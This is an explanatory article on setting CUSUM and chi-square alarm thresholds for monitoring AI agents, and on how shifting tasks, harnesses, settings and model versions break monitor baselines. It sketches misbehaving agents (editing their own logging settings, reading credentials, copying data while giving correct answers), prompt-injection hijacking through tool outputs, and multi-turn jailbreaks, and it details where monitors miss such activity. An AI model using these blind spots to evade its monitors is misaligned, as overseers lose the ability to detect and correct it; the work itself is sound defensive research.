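# Setting thresholds for cumulative-evidence alarms when normal AI agent behaviour keeps changing

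## How CUSUM and chi-square alarms work, and what they assume

A cumulative-evidence alarm is a statistical rule that adds up small departures from normal in a stream of measurements and signals when the total passes a limit. The best-known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The related chi-square detector squares each departure and signals when one square, or a sum of recent ones, is too large. Both belong to change-point detection, a field that grew out of quality control in factories. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) lists power networks, internet traffic and computer security among its later uses.

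Monitoring AI agents is a new use for these alarms. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next call. Its action stream is the sequence of steps it takes. A monitor, often a second language model or a small classifier, gives each step a score that is higher when the step looks more suspicious, and the alarm uses those scores as its input.

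An alarm's reliability depends on its baseline, the assumed distribution of scores under normal behaviour. If the baseline is right, an operator can calculate the false-alarm rate in advance. But an agent's normal behaviour changes with its task, prompt, tools and model version, which makes the scores nonstationary, meaning that their distribution changes over time. The operator therefore needs to know how much the false-alarm rate moves when normal behaviour changes, which methods can cope, and how much misbehaviour the variation could hide.

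### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent opens a file containing credentials, installs a package the task didn't call for, and contacts an unfamiliar address. Honest agents occasionally do each of these things. A monitor that judges one step at a time can either stop the agent at every unusual step or let them all pass, and neither works well.

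The operator first collects calibration runs, which are agent runs believed to be free of misbehaviour. The operator then subtracts the average calibration score from every new score and divides by the standard deviation of the calibration scores. If normal scores on this scale follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score of 2.2 or more occurs by chance in about 1.4% of normal steps, or roughly three times in a 200-step run. If misbehaviour raises the average score by one standard deviation, a score of 1.9 is only about four times as probable from a misbehaving agent as from an honest one, which is too little evidence to justify shutting the agent down.

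Several such scores close together are stronger evidence of a change than one alone. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean explain that, in factories, a chart that uses only the current observation works well for large, abrupt shifts but ignores earlier ones, whereas accumulating evidence across recent observations reveals a small, persistent shift much faster.

CUSUM keeps a single number, the running total S, which starts at 0. When the score x_t arrives at step t, the total becomes

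S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and the alarm fires once S_t reaches the threshold h. The total then goes back to 0 and the count begins again. The constant k is the slack. Normal scores average 0, so with a slack of 0.5 a normal step lowers the total by 0.5 on average, and the total spends most of its time at or near zero. The floor at zero matters too. Without it, a long stretch of good behaviour would build up a deep negative balance, and an agent that turned bad would have all of that to work off before the alarm could fire.

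The running example from here on uses standardised scores with normal mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a slack of k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 5. Here are six steps of it, with invented scores:

| Step | What the agent does | Score x | x − 0.5 | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lists a directory | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | opens a file holding credentials | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | runs the test | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
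| 4 | installs an uncalled-for package | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | contacts an unfamiliar address | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 6 | edits its own logging settings | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

At step 1 the sum would be −0.9, so the floor sets it to 0. Step 2 raises the sum, and step 3, which looks ordinary, lowers it slightly. The alarm fires at step 6, though no single score is higher than 2.2.

The slack of 0.5 comes from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is after the change with how probable it was before. Wang and Xie derive CUSUM from this ratio. If f₀ is the distribution before the change and f₁ is the distribution after it, each observation x adds log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) to the sum. Since nobody knows when the change began, the rule uses the starting point that makes the sum largest. The recursion with the floor at zero computes this maximum and stores only the last total. For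 normal scores with standard deviation 1 whose mean rises from 0 to 1, each contribution is x − 0.5. The running example is therefore the likelihood-ratio rule for a shift of one standard deviation, and in general the right slack is half the shift one wants to catch.

A total of 5.5 means that the scores from step 2 onwards are e^5.5, or about 245, times as probable under the shifted distribution as under the normal one. The odds that the agent has misbehaved are not necessarily 245 to 1, because the total is calculated from the starting point that makes it largest, and misbehaviour may have been rare to begin with.

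### The chi-square detector

Control engineers often use something simpler. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, study industrial plants in which an attacker may falsify the sensor readings (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems). A filter predicts each reading, and the detector works on the residual r, the difference between reading and prediction. It computes

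z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals when nothing is wrong, and it fires if z is larger than a threshold α. With one standardised score per step, z is just the square of the score.

The threshold follows from the baseline in one line. If the residuals are normal with covariance Σ, then z has a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements per step. For a target false-alarm rate A, the fraction of normal steps that set off the alarm, the formula is

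α = 2P⁻¹(m/2, 1 − A)

Here P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularised lower incomplete gamma function, which most statistics packages supply. A chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom stays below α with probability 1 − A. For one dimension and a 1% false-alarm rate, α is 6.63, so the alarm fires when a score lies more than 2.58 standard deviations from normal. The largest square among the six steps above is 2.2² = 4.84, so this detector would not have fired at any of them.

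Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, describe a chi-square detector with memory, which sums z over the last ℓ steps. Since sums of independent chi-square variables are also chi-square, the threshold becomes 2P⁻¹(mℓ/2, 1 − A). For five steps, one dimension and a 1% false-alarm rate, that is 15.09. The last five squares in the table add up to 15.46, so the windowed detector also fires at step 6, though only narrowly. The threshold per step falls as the window gets longer. For twenty steps the threshold is 37.57, or 1.88 per step, compared with 6.63 for a step judged alone. Tunga and colleagues place the windowed detector between the static detector and CUSUM. A window of one step gives the static detector, and a long window acts somewhat like CUSUM without the return to zero.

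The windowed formula sets the share of windows whose sum is too large, but neighbouring windows overlap in most of their steps, so false alarms come in clumps. The mean time to the first false alarm is therefore longer than 1/A, the figure for the static detector.

Squaring also discards the direction of a deviation. This makes sense for a pressure gauge, where an attacker can push the reading up or down, but it is odd for a suspicion score, because an unusually low score would also set off the alarm. The CUSUM that Murguia and Ruths analyse also ignores direction, since it accumulates z rather than the raw deviation. Its slack must be larger than m, the average of z when nothing is wrong, or the total would eventually reach any threshold even without an attack. The running example accumulates raw scores and reacts only to upward shifts.

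### How long until a false alarm

A CUSUM is usually judged by its average run length, the mean number of steps until the alarm fires. An operator wants this to be long when there is no misbehaviour, since any alarm is then false, and short after a shift, when it is the mean time to detection. The standard design method, as described by the statistical software maker SAS, is to choose h and k so that both run lengths are acceptable.

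An exact value is hard to compute by hand, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is easy, and *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) sets it out in the form used here:

ARL = (e^(−2Db) + 2Db − 1) / (2D²), with D = mean score − k and b = h + 1.166

When D is 0, the formula reduces to b². The total moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold, and the 1.166 corrects for this.

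In the running example b is 6.166. With normal behaviour D = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the formula gives (476.3 − 6.17 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 steps to a false alarm. If misbehaviour raises the mean score to 1, D becomes +0.5 and the alarm takes about 10 steps. The threshold affects the two figures very differently:

| Threshold h | Mean steps to a false alarm | Mean steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
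|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 2,573 | 12.3 |

Raising the threshold by one unit adds two steps of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. This trade-off makes CUSUM attractive, and it depends on D being negative when behaviour is normal.

Giving the single-step chi-square detector the same average run length of 938 raises its threshold from 6.63 to about 10.7. It then takes about 87 steps on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, against 10 for CUSUM. Some of that gap comes from testing for shifts in both directions, but a single-step rule that tested only for high scores would still take about 52. Accumulation isn't needed to detect flagrant misbehaviour, since the single-step detector catches a jump of four standard deviations in a little over one step, while CUSUM takes about two.

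Siegmund's formula assumes normally distributed scores. Murguia and Ruths use a more general numerical method, which goes back to Brook and Evans. It divides the range from 0 to the threshold into narrow cells and uses the distribution of scores under normal behaviour to compute the probability that the total moves from each cell to every other cell in one step. It treats everything beyond the threshold as a single cell that the total cannot leave, then solves a set of linear equations for the mean number of steps until the total gets there. Narrower cells bring the answer as close as needed to the true mean run length, and a search over thresholds finds the one that gives the false-alarm rate the operator asked for. The method works for a score distribution of any shape but requires that distribution as an input.

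A detector with an average run length of 938 steps can raise a false alarm much sooner, because run lengths vary widely. In a simulation by the software firm SigmaXL, a CUSUM set up for a mean of about 370 steps had a median of 255, so half the runs ended in a false alarm within 255 steps. The run length distribution is exactly geometric for the static chi-square detector and nearly geometric for CUSUM, so with an average of 938, the chance of a false alarm within n steps is roughly 1 − e^(−n/938). That is about 10% after 100 steps, 19% after 200 and 66% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% the longer an honest stream runs.

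The average run length and the probability of ever raising a false alarm therefore measure different things, and which one matters depends on the deployment. An operator with one long-lived agent and a reviewer on call can tolerate a false alarm every 938 steps on average. An operator with 1,000 separate 50-step runs a day will see 40 to 50 false alarms daily, even though each run is far shorter than 938 steps. If an alarm shuts the agent down, the operator may want the chance of any false alarm in a 1,000-step run to be at most 1%. That requires an average run length of about 100,000, which in the running example means a threshold near 9.7 and a detection delay of about 20 steps instead of 10. No fixed CUSUM threshold can bound the probability of a false alarm over an unlimited stream, but alarms built on e-processes can. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value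 stays at or below 1 while behaviour is normal.

### What the optimality result says, and its premises

CUSUM is provably optimal, as papers that adopt it often say, in a precise sense that took three decades to establish. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, Page judged his rule by two run lengths: the mean time to a false alarm, and the mean time to detection when the change is present from the first observation. The second measure is generous because real changes can begin at times when they are harder to detect.

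Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, replaced it with a worst case. Among all rules whose average run length to a false alarm is at least γ, the best is the one with the smallest worst-case delay. The worst case covers every possible time of the change and everything that might have happened beforehand. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this quantity as the longest average delay, guaranteed regardless of how the observations behaved before the change. Lorden proved that CUSUM attains the minimum in the limit as γ grows, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, calls the first optimality result for this minimax problem. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal, not only in the limit.

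Lorden's theory also explains the table of thresholds. For large γ, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below log γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy it is to tell the two distributions apart. For normal scores with a shift of δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2. At δ = 1 it is 0.5, so multiplying the run length by e adds two steps to this minimum delay. Halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long for the same protection against false alarms, even with the slack retuned. Weak signs of misbehaviour therefore take a long time to detect, whatever rule is applied to the same scores.

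The proof assumes that the distributions before and after the change are both known, which is how *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, sets up the standard problem. It also assumes that the observations are independent, with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. An agent's action stream fits each of these assumptions poorly, and the consequences differ considerably from one assumption to another.

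The assumption about the distribution after the change is the least worrying. A wrong guess slows detection but doesn't affect the false-alarm rate, which depends only on how scores behave when nothing is wrong. Murguia and Ruths point out that the post-change distribution is unknown when the change is an attack, because an adversary can produce any sequence, including one that keeps changing. Wang and Xie suggest using the smallest change worth detecting, and they review variants that run several CUSUMs side by side or estimate the new distribution as they go.

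Independence is harder to assume for an agent, because it reads the output of one step before it chooses the next. A single awkward file can make ten steps in a row look strange. Positively correlated scores arrive in streaks, which CUSUM accumulates, so false alarms come sooner. *Change, dependence, and discovery* recounts how Lai, in 1998, extended CUSUM's optimality result to dependent observations, where it holds in the limit under certain regularity conditions. But the statistic then uses the distribution of each observation given all the earlier ones, which requires knowing far more about normal behaviour than a mean and a standard deviation.

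Every run length above assumes a known baseline, in which normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they don't, the figure of 938 is wrong, possibly by a lot. Wang and Xie note that CUSUM is optimal only when the distributions before and after the change are both known precisely, and that it performs worse as the error in them grows. At the least, they say, the average contribution of a step has to be negative before the change and positive after it. They also say that an uncertain baseline makes false alarms harder to control but, like most of the literature, they mostly set the problem aside because there is usually plenty of data from before the change.

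### Why a sensor can have a fixed baseline and an agent may not

The assumption that normal behaviour stays statistically the same is reasonable for the systems these rules were developed for. The plant in Murguia and Ruths's analysis obeys fixed linear equations with random noise of constant covariance. Once the filter has settled, the covariance of the residuals is also constant, and an engineer can calculate it from the equations. A gauge's noise will be much the same next month as it is today, and if the gauge wears out, engineers want an alarm anyway.

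Wang and Xie name two situations in which one may treat the baseline as known: when someone understands the physical nature of the process, or when there is enough history to estimate it. We have no such physical understanding of an agent. We have plenty of history, but old scores are useful only while new ones come from the same source, and an agent's scores come from a changing program doing changing work. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, include this in their definition of a generative agent, whose behaviour may change when its underlying model, tools, context or surroundings change. None of those changes is misbehaviour, but any of them could move the scores. Thresholds also don't necessarily transfer between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that alarm rules developed on one language model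 failed validation when applied unchanged to two others.

Proposals to monitor language models by change detection have multiplied in 2026. The most general is *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), by Yao Xie, who also co-wrote the tutorial on change-point detection. Xie proposes that operators give each completed interaction a single score, such as one for safety or reliability, and run an alarm on the sequence of scores. The alarm's threshold would control false alarms "under a reference regime", where a regime is a stretch of time in which normal scores keep the same distribution. An alarm might lead to an audit, human review or recalibration. Xie warns that the textbook model, with one distribution before the change and another after, may not fit, and suggests watching for changes in the distribution of each score given the past. The article does not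 test the proposal or explain how to set the threshold when the reference regime itself keeps changing.

Other proposals come with experiments. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation, where the risk score of any one turn is weak and noisy. It converts each score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations and adds the difference to a running total. When the total is high but inconclusive, a small model simulates hostile and harmless continuations to help decide whether to raise the alarm. On three benchmarks, the system raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the target model complied, with false positives in 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the model's uncertainty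 about each token in a single prompt, to find text that an attacker has appended.

The classical design relies on slack, but *SafeDream* subtracts only the benign average, and the main experiments on adversarial prompts set the slack to zero. This corresponds to D = 0 in Siegmund's formula, where the time to a false alarm grows only with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. The difference hardly matters over a conversation of eight or nine turns, but it would over an agent run of a thousand steps. The study of adversarial prompts also chose its threshold to maximise F1, a score that balances missed attacks against false alarms on labelled examples, so the threshold doesn't guarantee how long the system will run before a false alarm.

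*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) shows that a poor model of the scores can delay an alarm even when the change is sharp. It treats the token at which a language model starts making things up as the change-point. In theory, a detector could react in about 1.3 tokens, but a CUSUM that assumed normal distributions took 41. The paper attributes the delay to that assumption, because a normal distribution with independent components did not fit the 33 tracked features.

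## How normal agent behaviour changes, and what that did to tested monitors

In the running example, nonstationary behaviour could mean that next week's tasks raise the average honest score from 0 to 0.3, or that a model update raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.4, without any misbehaviour. CUSUM reacts to a rise in the average score whatever the cause, so an operator can't tell from the alarm alone whether the agent is misbehaving or just has different tasks.

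Before blaming a changed baseline, the operator should rule out three other sources of false alarms, because each needs a different fix.

The agent may be erratic. If its scores vary widely when it behaves honestly, but in the same way every week, the calibration runs will capture that variation. The operator then divides by a larger standard deviation and gets the intended false-alarm rate, but detection is slower because the same misbehaviour amounts to fewer standard deviations.

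Steps may also depend on one another, as when one awkward file makes a series of steps look strange. But if awkward files turn up at a steady rate, the distribution of whole runs stays the same. The operator can then skip the run-length formulas and instead run the CUSUM over each calibration run, record its highest total, and pick a threshold that only 5% of those totals exceed.

The monitor may have changed instead of the agent. A language model used as a monitor may score the same step differently after an update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studies models that grade search results, found that Llama 3.1 wrongly graded 6.7% of the items that Llama 3 had graded correctly. Rescoring some old recorded steps will reveal such a change.

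### How much agents vary when nothing changes

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much agents vary from one run to the next when their situation stays the same. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces. Some tasks were precise, such as booking a 30-minute meeting with a named person. Others were deliberately vague, such as "What should I focus on this week?" Yagubyan simulated the ten tools, including a calendar, an inbox and a calculator, so that the same input always gave the same output and any variation between runs started with the model.

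The study compares runs in two ways. For tool-sequence similarity, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into another's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. For argument consistency, it compares the arguments the agent passed to the tool at each step, dividing the number of name-and-value pairs that two calls share by the number of distinct pairs across both. If two calls have two arguments each and agree on only one, they score one third, because they share one of three distinct pairs.

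Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but gave them different search terms, date formats or wording. Runs succeeded 90.2% of the time where tool sequences were consistent and 61.2% where they weren't. Argument consistency had no significant relation to success, so variation in arguments was harmless as far as Yagubyan could tell. A monitor that treats unusual arguments as suspicious will therefore pick up a lot of meaningless variation.

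All of that is constant noise, though, and calibration runs on the same tasks would capture it. The trouble starts with the differences between types of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 4 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Several tools in a chain | 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Retrieval | 4 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Computation | 3 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 4 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

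Argument consistency averaged 0.72 across the four structured task types and 0.52 for ambiguous requests. A monitor that scored each step by how far its arguments differed from those in an earlier run of the same task would therefore give an average score of about 0.28 on structured tasks and 0.48 on ambiguous ones. If one task in ten is ambiguous, the overall average is 0.30. If users become vaguer and half the tasks are ambiguous, it rises to 0.38, even though the agent handles each kind of task as it did before.

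These figures are rough. The test used only four ambiguous tasks, with ten runs per model, one sampling temperature and one short system prompt. Argument consistency also matches calls by step number, so one extra call near the start misaligns all the later ones and makes the arguments look less consistent than they are. The tools were simulated, and real tools would add variation because their results change from day to day. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the levels may have changed since, though vague requests probably still produce more varied behaviour than precise ones.

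### Tasks, instructions, tools and models

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) found that a detector can perform much worse when an agent's tasks change. Zavrak trained classifiers to recognise sessions in which an attacker had altered the inputs or outputs of tools. One set used only metadata: the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response. These classifiers had an AUROC of 0.898 when test sessions came from the same tasks as the training sessions, and 0.640 when the tasks were new. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen unattacked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zavrak attributes the drop to the classifiers learning much more about which tools go with which task than about attacks.

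The dataset's honest sessions came from eight models, but the attacks targeted only one, so a classifier could do well on it partly by recognising the model.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), however, found in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that, on a different dataset, a classifier using only counts of tool calls did as well on new tasks (0.788) as on a standard test split (0.777). In their data, all tasks within a domain share the same set of tools, so new tasks may be a problem mainly when they bring new tools or new patterns of tool use.

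People often edit agents' instructions, and these edits can also change the normal sequence of steps. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) studied revisions to Skills, which are files of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. On 80 tasks, the revised instructions raised the rate at which agents took a required action by an average of 0.23 across four agents (95% interval 0.15 to 0.31). Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0.62 to 0.81. Agents with the revised instructions also ran fewer commands. The person making such an edit may not know that an alarm depends on the old sequence.

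The harness, the program that gives the model tools, formats their output and runs the loop, may matter even more. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared the mix of actions that coding agents took in four harnesses. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was between 0.17 and 0.35 bits for the same model in two different harnesses, but at most 0.0029 bits for two differently trained variants of the model in the same harness.

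Even an ordinary harness update can change an agent's behaviour substantially. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed a coding agent through successive releases of its harness. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, tool calls per task rose from 9.19 to 10.59 and token use more than doubled, from 259,000 to about 600,000. Large changes like these passed all the project's automated checks because the checks tested only whether the agent ran without errors.

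Changing a model's settings can also change its behaviour. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) kept the model and harness fixed and raised the reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model puts into a task. GPT-5.5 went from 24.2 tool actions per task at medium effort to 43.4 at the highest, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 31.3 at the lowest effort to 54.4 at the highest. Longer runs produce more false alarms per run even if the distribution of scores stays the same. In the running example, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2.5% in a 24-step run and 4.5% in a 43-step run, so an operator would see false alarms per task nearly double after changing this one setting.

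Evidence on how agent behaviour changes when the model itself is updated is limited. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* reports that successive releases of Claude Opus and GPT changed the structure of their commands and left more compressed traces. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude versions on coding prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in metadata, and several versions changed how they reported errors. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the cause was an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but a single failure could also come from ordinary sampling randomness.

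*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) gives stronger evidence of unannounced model changes. It used GPT-4o as a judge, and an effect that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 appeared in none of the eight runs in June, although the protocol and dated model name were the same. The paper infers that the provider updated the model without announcing it. This is one case, and the model was judging rather than acting, but agents depend on the same kind of service. An operator who recalibrates only when the model name changes could miss such an update.

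### Long sessions and the pace of steps

Behaviour can also change within a session, even when the task, tools and model stay the same. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* measured this in 100-turn dialogues in which a model tracked, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and answered a question at every turn. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues. Their accuracy fell from about 0.6 over the first five turns to about 0.1 after turn 20.

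Accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 0.10 and 0.14 even in dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions were not the reason for the low accuracy. When each request carried a correct summary of the current state instead of the transcript, accuracy on the same dialogues was between 0.82 and 0.86. The summary removes both the long transcript and the model's earlier mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

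Accuracy began to decline at the first turn, so there was no normal period from which to set an alarm's baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* set aside 12 dialogues per model, with questions of steady difficulty, to define normal behaviour and fix the thresholds, but accuracy collapsed in those dialogues too. In most configurations, no threshold for accuracy alarms kept false alarms down to 5%. Alarms on other measures caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty.

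One of those measures, which the study called stability, moved the wrong way. Stability is how similar the model's answers are when it responds repeatedly to the same context. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had settled on a wrong account of the state and kept repeating it, so an alarm that watched for falling stability would not have gone off.

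The versions with a state summary avoid the collapse, so only the scheduled changes remain. Even in these versions, a CUSUM on accuracy developed on GPT-4o-mini detected the change in only 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on logical coherence detected it in 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues in which nothing changed.

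Twelve dialogues are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If an alarm stays silent through n independent honest runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 22% for 12 runs. It takes 59 silent runs to bring the limit below 5%. An operator who recalibrates after every change of prompt, tool or model needs that many silent runs each time to confirm even a 5% target.

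The study tested models well short of the strongest available, in question-and-answer dialogues without tools. It could compute accuracy only because every question had an exact answer, which an operator usually won't have. The collapse it found may be less severe in current agents, especially those that keep notes outside the conversation. But any behaviour that changes steadily from the first step will cause the same problem for a baseline taken from the start of the run.

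Some monitors are also sensitive to how fast the agent works, because they let old evidence fade with clock time, whereas CUSUM subtracts its slack once per step. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested such monitors on 20 recorded runs of a coding agent. In the simplest version, each step that ends in an error adds 0.15 to a total that halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm is on whenever the total is 0.7 or more. Modgil replayed the runs with different gaps between the steps. With no gap, the alarm came on in every run and then stayed on almost continuously, but with gaps of 60 seconds or more it never came on.

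In 60 seconds the total decays to 75.8% of its value. With steps 60 seconds apart, even if an agent made an error at every step, the total would level off at 0.15/(1 − 0.758), or 0.62, which is below the threshold. A CUSUM counting the same errors per step fired at the same steps however long the gap between steps.

Modgil also timed a real agent loop and found a median gap of 1.53 seconds, close to the end of the range where the alarm is always on. The sample was 65 gaps, recorded with a small, fast model on small code repositories. Long reasoning, software builds and waits for human approval can take more than a minute, so the same monitor could plausibly be always on in one deployment of an agent and silent in another. The simplest fix is to measure time in agent steps instead of seconds. An agent that works twice as fast will still produce twice as many false alarms per day, but the false-alarm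 rate per step will stay at the level the operator chose.

### A CUSUM monitor moved to another model

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) provides the most direct test of an outdated baseline. Dubey trained monitors only on healthy runs. The main monitor uses a small recurrent network to predict the next step's measurements, which cover the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action such as the tool used and the time taken. A CUSUM then accumulates the prediction errors. Dubey set the alarm threshold from the highest total in each healthy run, usually so that about 5% of those runs would trigger it. Setting it this way accounts for dependence between steps, leaving the change in the baseline to be tested.

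The full collection has 2,823 runs from three local models and one commercial one. Most of the failures are faults that Dubey introduced on purpose: loops, cascades of tool errors, drift from the goal and corrupted tool results. None involves an agent working against its operator, so the results are better evidence of how the alarm handles honest runs than of how well it would catch sabotage.

Dubey calibrated the monitor on qwen2.5:7b and then used it on llama3.1:8b, with the same tasks, tools and planned faults. It gave a false alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC was 0.527, so it ranked failed runs above healthy ones about as often as chance would. After recalibration on healthy runs of the new model, AUROC was 0.885, so the failures were detectable and the old baseline had caused the poor detection.

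A higher threshold would not have fixed the transferred monitor. Its ranking was at chance level, so raising the threshold would have reduced detections at about the same rate as false alarms. The scores themselves were the problem, because prediction error measured against the wrong model's usual behaviour mostly reflects the difference between the two models.

Dubey doesn't report how many healthy runs the 75% is based on, so its margin of error is unknown. Changing from one family of models to another is also a bigger step than most updates. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter qwen model to the 3-billion one also reduced the monitor to chance level, but recalibration in that case only raised AUROC to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may just have been hard to detect. The 75% is therefore not a reliable estimate for a routine version update, but it shows how far an alarm can miss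 its target of around 5% when only the model changes.

The evidence on sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each choice of token, is more confusing. At a temperature of 0.9, the monitor gave false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, which Dubey attributes to the temperature. However, the baseline for those runs was taken at the same temperature, so a mismatch between the two can't be the whole explanation. There were also only dozens of healthy runs, and a threshold estimated from so few can easily be far off. In another comparison, with 38 healthy runs at 0.9 and 63 at 0.2, the false-alarm rates were almost equal, at 16% and 17%, but the share of failures caught was lower at the higher temperature, at 40% compared with 54%. This evidence supports holding temperature fixed during calibration, but its effect on false alarms is unsettled.

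All these rates are well above 5%, including the 17% on the 63 runs at the normal temperature. On those same runs, Dubey also tried a method that needs no baseline, in which a program used the tool results the agent had received to recompute the total it reported. This caught 60% of the failures, or 96% with a further check that the agent had made every required call. It gave no false alarms on the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor gave 11. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in this batch, which would normally make the result suspect. But on 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% of the failures, or 93% with the further check, again with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs.

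Such checks keep working when the model changes because they compare the answer with the evidence rather than with past behaviour. They also worked on llama3.1:8b without any adjustment, though only ten of its runs were healthy. However, they require someone to know what a correct run must contain. Someone can recompute a sum or look up a required call, but no such rule exists for most of the things an agent might do wrong. For example, a check on the final total won't detect that an agent copied the customer list while calculating the correct sum.

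Accumulating evidence improved detection, especially when many steps followed the fault. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with one that evaluated each step separately, over 1,002 runs with introduced faults. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was higher by 0.09 when at most three steps followed the fault, and by 0.40 when nine or more did. These alarms are therefore most useful in long runs, where normal behaviour also has the most opportunity to change.

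### Tools the detector has never seen

Abbasi and colleagues tested a more gradual change. Their detectors are trained classifiers that score each session once, after it ends, rather than keeping a running total. But they also learn normal behaviour from past data and apply a fixed threshold to new data. The main dataset, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic sessions in which an agent uses some of 103 tools for email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In some sessions, text planted in a tool's output has hijacked the agent.

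They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also occurs in the training data. To lower it without changing anything else, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools at test time:

| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positives, all known | False positives, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
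| General behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| General behaviour and the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The most detailed detector performs best when every tool is known, but the ranking reverses completely when none are. The rankings cross somewhere between 77.5% and 48.3% coverage, so the more detailed detectors have already lost their advantage when about half the calls go to new tools. An operator who picked the detector with the best score on familiar tools would have picked the one whose performance drops most when the tools change.

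The sequence detector represents every unknown tool by a single placeholder. No training session contained an unknown tool, so training never gave the placeholder a sensible value. Sessions full of placeholders therefore scored far higher than honest training sessions and crossed the threshold. To remedy this, Abbasi and colleagues replaced a random 20% of tool names with the placeholder during training. This held the sequence detector's false positives between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage, although its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

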